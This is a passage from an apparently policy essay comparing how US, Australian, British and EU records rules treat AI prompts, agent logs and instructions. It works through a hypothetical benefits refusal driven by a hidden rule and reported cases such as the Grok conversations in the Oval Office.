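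NARA's defenders can rightly answer that the guidance treats it the same way, because an official who approves a recommendation has relied on it to make a decision, and that the Act separately requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, whatever tools they use. These points cover the recommendation fairly well, but they cover the official's prompt less well. NARA's example of a prompt that counts as a record is one that staff have already saved in an agency system, so an official who uses a chatbot outside that system and saves nothing can easily conclude that there was never a record. As with the European Commission president's texts, the person with the most to hide is the first to decide whether there is a record to keep.

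In Washington State, AI prompts and answers that relate to public business are public records, according to Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024). King County, which includes Seattle, follows the same rule and sets the retention period by each exchange's content and purpose. North Carolina officials generally may destroy prompts only as a retention schedule allows, according to UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*.

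An agency can classify a prompt as a record without keeping it for long. A federal schedule could let agencies delete ordinary prompts after 180 days. At four kilobytes for each prompt and its answer, the government would store only about 17 terabytes at any time. Staff would delete the prompts under a published rule that outsiders could comment on, and anyone who suspected wrongdoing would have six months to ask for a hold. The main drawback would be the loss of privacy, since people tell chatbots personal things.

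Washington's rule has already exposed uses of AI that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In 2025 reporters used the state's public records law to obtain ChatGPT conversations from two cities, according to an article by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg excerpted in Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026). They found that half of the Bellingham mayor's letter seeking state funds for a Native American tribe came word for word from ChatGPT. They also reported alleged bid-rigging through prompts. Reporters tend to publish the most embarrassing material, so these cases do not show how often prompts contain anything important.

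Prompts can be lost or hard to find even when a rule makes every one of them a record. If staff at a public port use a chatbot without a designated account, the chats may not be saved, which could amount to unlawful destruction. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* warns that chats scattered across individual accounts may be saved but missed in a search. Giving staff an official account that saves everything solves much of this problem, and probably helps more than any definition of a record.

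Other agencies have kept prompts but refused to release them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld prompts it had used in writing policy, citing an exemption for internal deliberations, and Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chatbot conversations on similar grounds. Zansberg thinks such material should generally be open to requests, but no court had published a decision on the question when he wrote. A court can still reverse a refusal if the prompts exist. NARA's guidance covers only the Federal Records Act. The Freedom of Information Act has its own test, so a requester might have a right to a prompt that NARA would not call a record, as long as nobody has deleted it.

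### The president's questions to Grok

*House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) describes a December 2025 meeting in which President Trump spent hours in the Oval Office questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, with Musk present. The account came from an official who was there and spoke to TIME. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok described Maduro as a deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The next month Trump ordered the operation that captured Maduro.

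In a letter of 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, told Trump that his AI prompts and the answers belonged to the United States and that the law required him to preserve them (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). The letter also covers the prompts of his staff and advisers. Raskin and Garcia asked for a briefing by 11 November but, as members of the minority, could not compel one. A Trump administration official replied that the White House preserves all the records the law requires, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That reply commits the White House to little while government lawyers are arguing in court that the Presidential Records Act is invalid.

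Raskin and Garcia have a stronger legal case than a critic of an ordinary agency would. The Presidential Records Act covers material that the president or his advisers create or receive in activities that "relate to or have an effect upon" his official duties. Asking a chatbot about a planned military operation plainly fits that description. But if somebody asked the questions through the account of a person outside government, the White House may have no copy to preserve.

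The official's account of the meeting is a poor substitute for the conversation with Grok. Grok would probably answer "Would Venezuelans celebrate if we captured Maduro?" differently from "What could go wrong if we captured Maduro?", and only the prompt would show which one was closer to what Trump asked. The full exchange would also show whether Grok mentioned risks that the official forgot.

Raskin and Garcia describe another case, which CNN reported in September 2026. The US military was preparing to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The intelligence report is a record, and the conversation should be one too under NARA's reliance test. But if the analyst never saved it, investigators can't tell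 whether the chatbot misread a good source or the analyst asked it to guess.

### How other governments treat AI material

Australian agencies start from a broader definition and often reach a similar result. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that an agency creates or receives as a government record. Most of it counts as working papers, which staff may destroy under a standing permission for low-value material. For example, they may delete a draft transcript of a routine meeting once they have filed the agreed minutes. They may also delete most prompts.

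The Australian rules become stricter as the AI does more of the deciding. Agencies must keep outputs that officials rely on for decisions, particularly if nobody changed them much, and may have to keep the prompts as well. Where a system makes decisions with minimal oversight, the agency should document how it works in general and how it reached each decision. The National Archives of Australia advises agencies to reconsider whether AI is suitable for a task if they cannot capture the evidence they need. That advice puts the burden on the agency before anything goes wrong, and NARA's guidance contains nothing like it.

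The Texas State Library and Archives Commission tells public bodies to classify a document by its purpose, regardless of whether a person or a program wrote it. For example, a press release that staff revise from an AI draft counts as a public relations record, and a city chatbot's exchanges with residents count as general correspondence. This rule is simple, and it stops agencies from treating AI output as a special case that no retention schedule covers. But the examples concern finished documents. A Texas benefits office that followed them would keep the man's letter, with its false reason, but would find no guidance on whether to keep the prompt. However, Texas's transport department has released staff conversations with ChatGPT in response to a records request.

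In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act covers any recorded information held by a public body or on its behalf, so a requester need not show that a prompt is a record. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used the Act to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. But the Act only gives a right to information that exists at the time of the request, and does not require ministers to save their conversations.

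The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty to keep logs. It classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Such a system must log events automatically, and the authority using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. The Act can exempt an agent that only does preparatory work, but not one that profiles people. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027.

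These logs are mainly for monitoring the system and tracing risks, and the Act does not expressly require them to include every prompt. Most benefits disputes also last longer than six months. A claimant who found a lawyer after seven months might learn that the office had lawfully deleted the log.

New York's RAISE Act regulates the companies that develop the most powerful models, not the offices that use them. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have made developers keep their safety plans and detailed test results for as long as they offered a model and five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, which mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither version would require anyone to keep the benefit official's prompt, though a developer's test results might help a court judge how reliable the model was.

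### What a court could reconstruct

If the man takes the office to court, the evidence would depend on which rules it had followed:

| Evidence | Under NARA's guidance | Under the Australian rules | What the court could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final letter | Keep with the claim file | Keep with the claim file | The stated reason |
| Agent's recommendation | Keep, though staff might delete it as intermediary | Keep, because the official relied on it | That the report's age was the reason |
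| First draft | May delete once the final letter exists | Probably keep, as a major draft | That somebody changed the reason |
| Official's prompt | Keep if staff saved it and used it officially | Probably keep, to explain the letter | That the official hid the reason on purpose |
| Agent's log | May delete unless the office uses it, for example in an investigation | Probably keep the parts that explain the decision | What the agent read, and that approval took 40 seconds |
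| Standing instructions | Probably keep, as code written for the agency | Keep, as criteria for decisions | That the rule applied to everyone, and perhaps who wrote it |

Washington State would treat all six as public records, with retention periods that depend on their content. The EU's law would require only the log to be kept, for at least six months.

Suppose only the letter, the claim form and the doctor's report survive. An American court would ask whether the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely ignored an important part of the problem. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) compares AI decisions to the existing legal problem of pretext, in which an agency's stated reason differs from its real one. The court might notice that the doctor thought the man could not work, and send the claim back for a better explanation.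 The man could then win without anyone discovering the six-month rule, and the other 1,999 people it affected would never hear of it.

The agent's recommendation would show the rule, but a court should be careful about treating it as a full explanation, because language models can give reasons that did not determine their answers. The recommendation is still good evidence of what the official read before approving the letter, which is often what a court needs to know.

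The standing instructions are better evidence of the cause because the court can test them. An expert could run the agent on the man's file 100 times with the manager's rule and 100 times without it. If it recommended refusal 96 times with the rule and 20 times without it, the rule almost certainly decided the case. The expert would need the claim documents, the exact instructions and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

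Even without a trace of the AI, a court might infer the rule from the office's decisions. Suppose the office has 200 claims with medical reports five to six months old and 200 with reports six to seven months old. If it refused 40% of the first group and 97% of the second, chance could not explain the difference, and a sudden jump at six months would be hard to explain except by a rule. The court could make this comparison only if the office had kept the claims it granted as well as those it refused. The comparison would not identify the manager or show that an official knowingly gave the man a false reason.

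Storing the traces would cost the office little. If the agent's recommendation, drafts, prompts and log came to 50 kilobytes a claim, 200,000 claims would take up 10 gigabytes. The standing instructions might fill only a page or two, but they apply to every claim the agent handles. The office would need to save each version with its dates and author, because a manager could add the six-month rule in March and remove it in June, and the current instructions would then look lawful.
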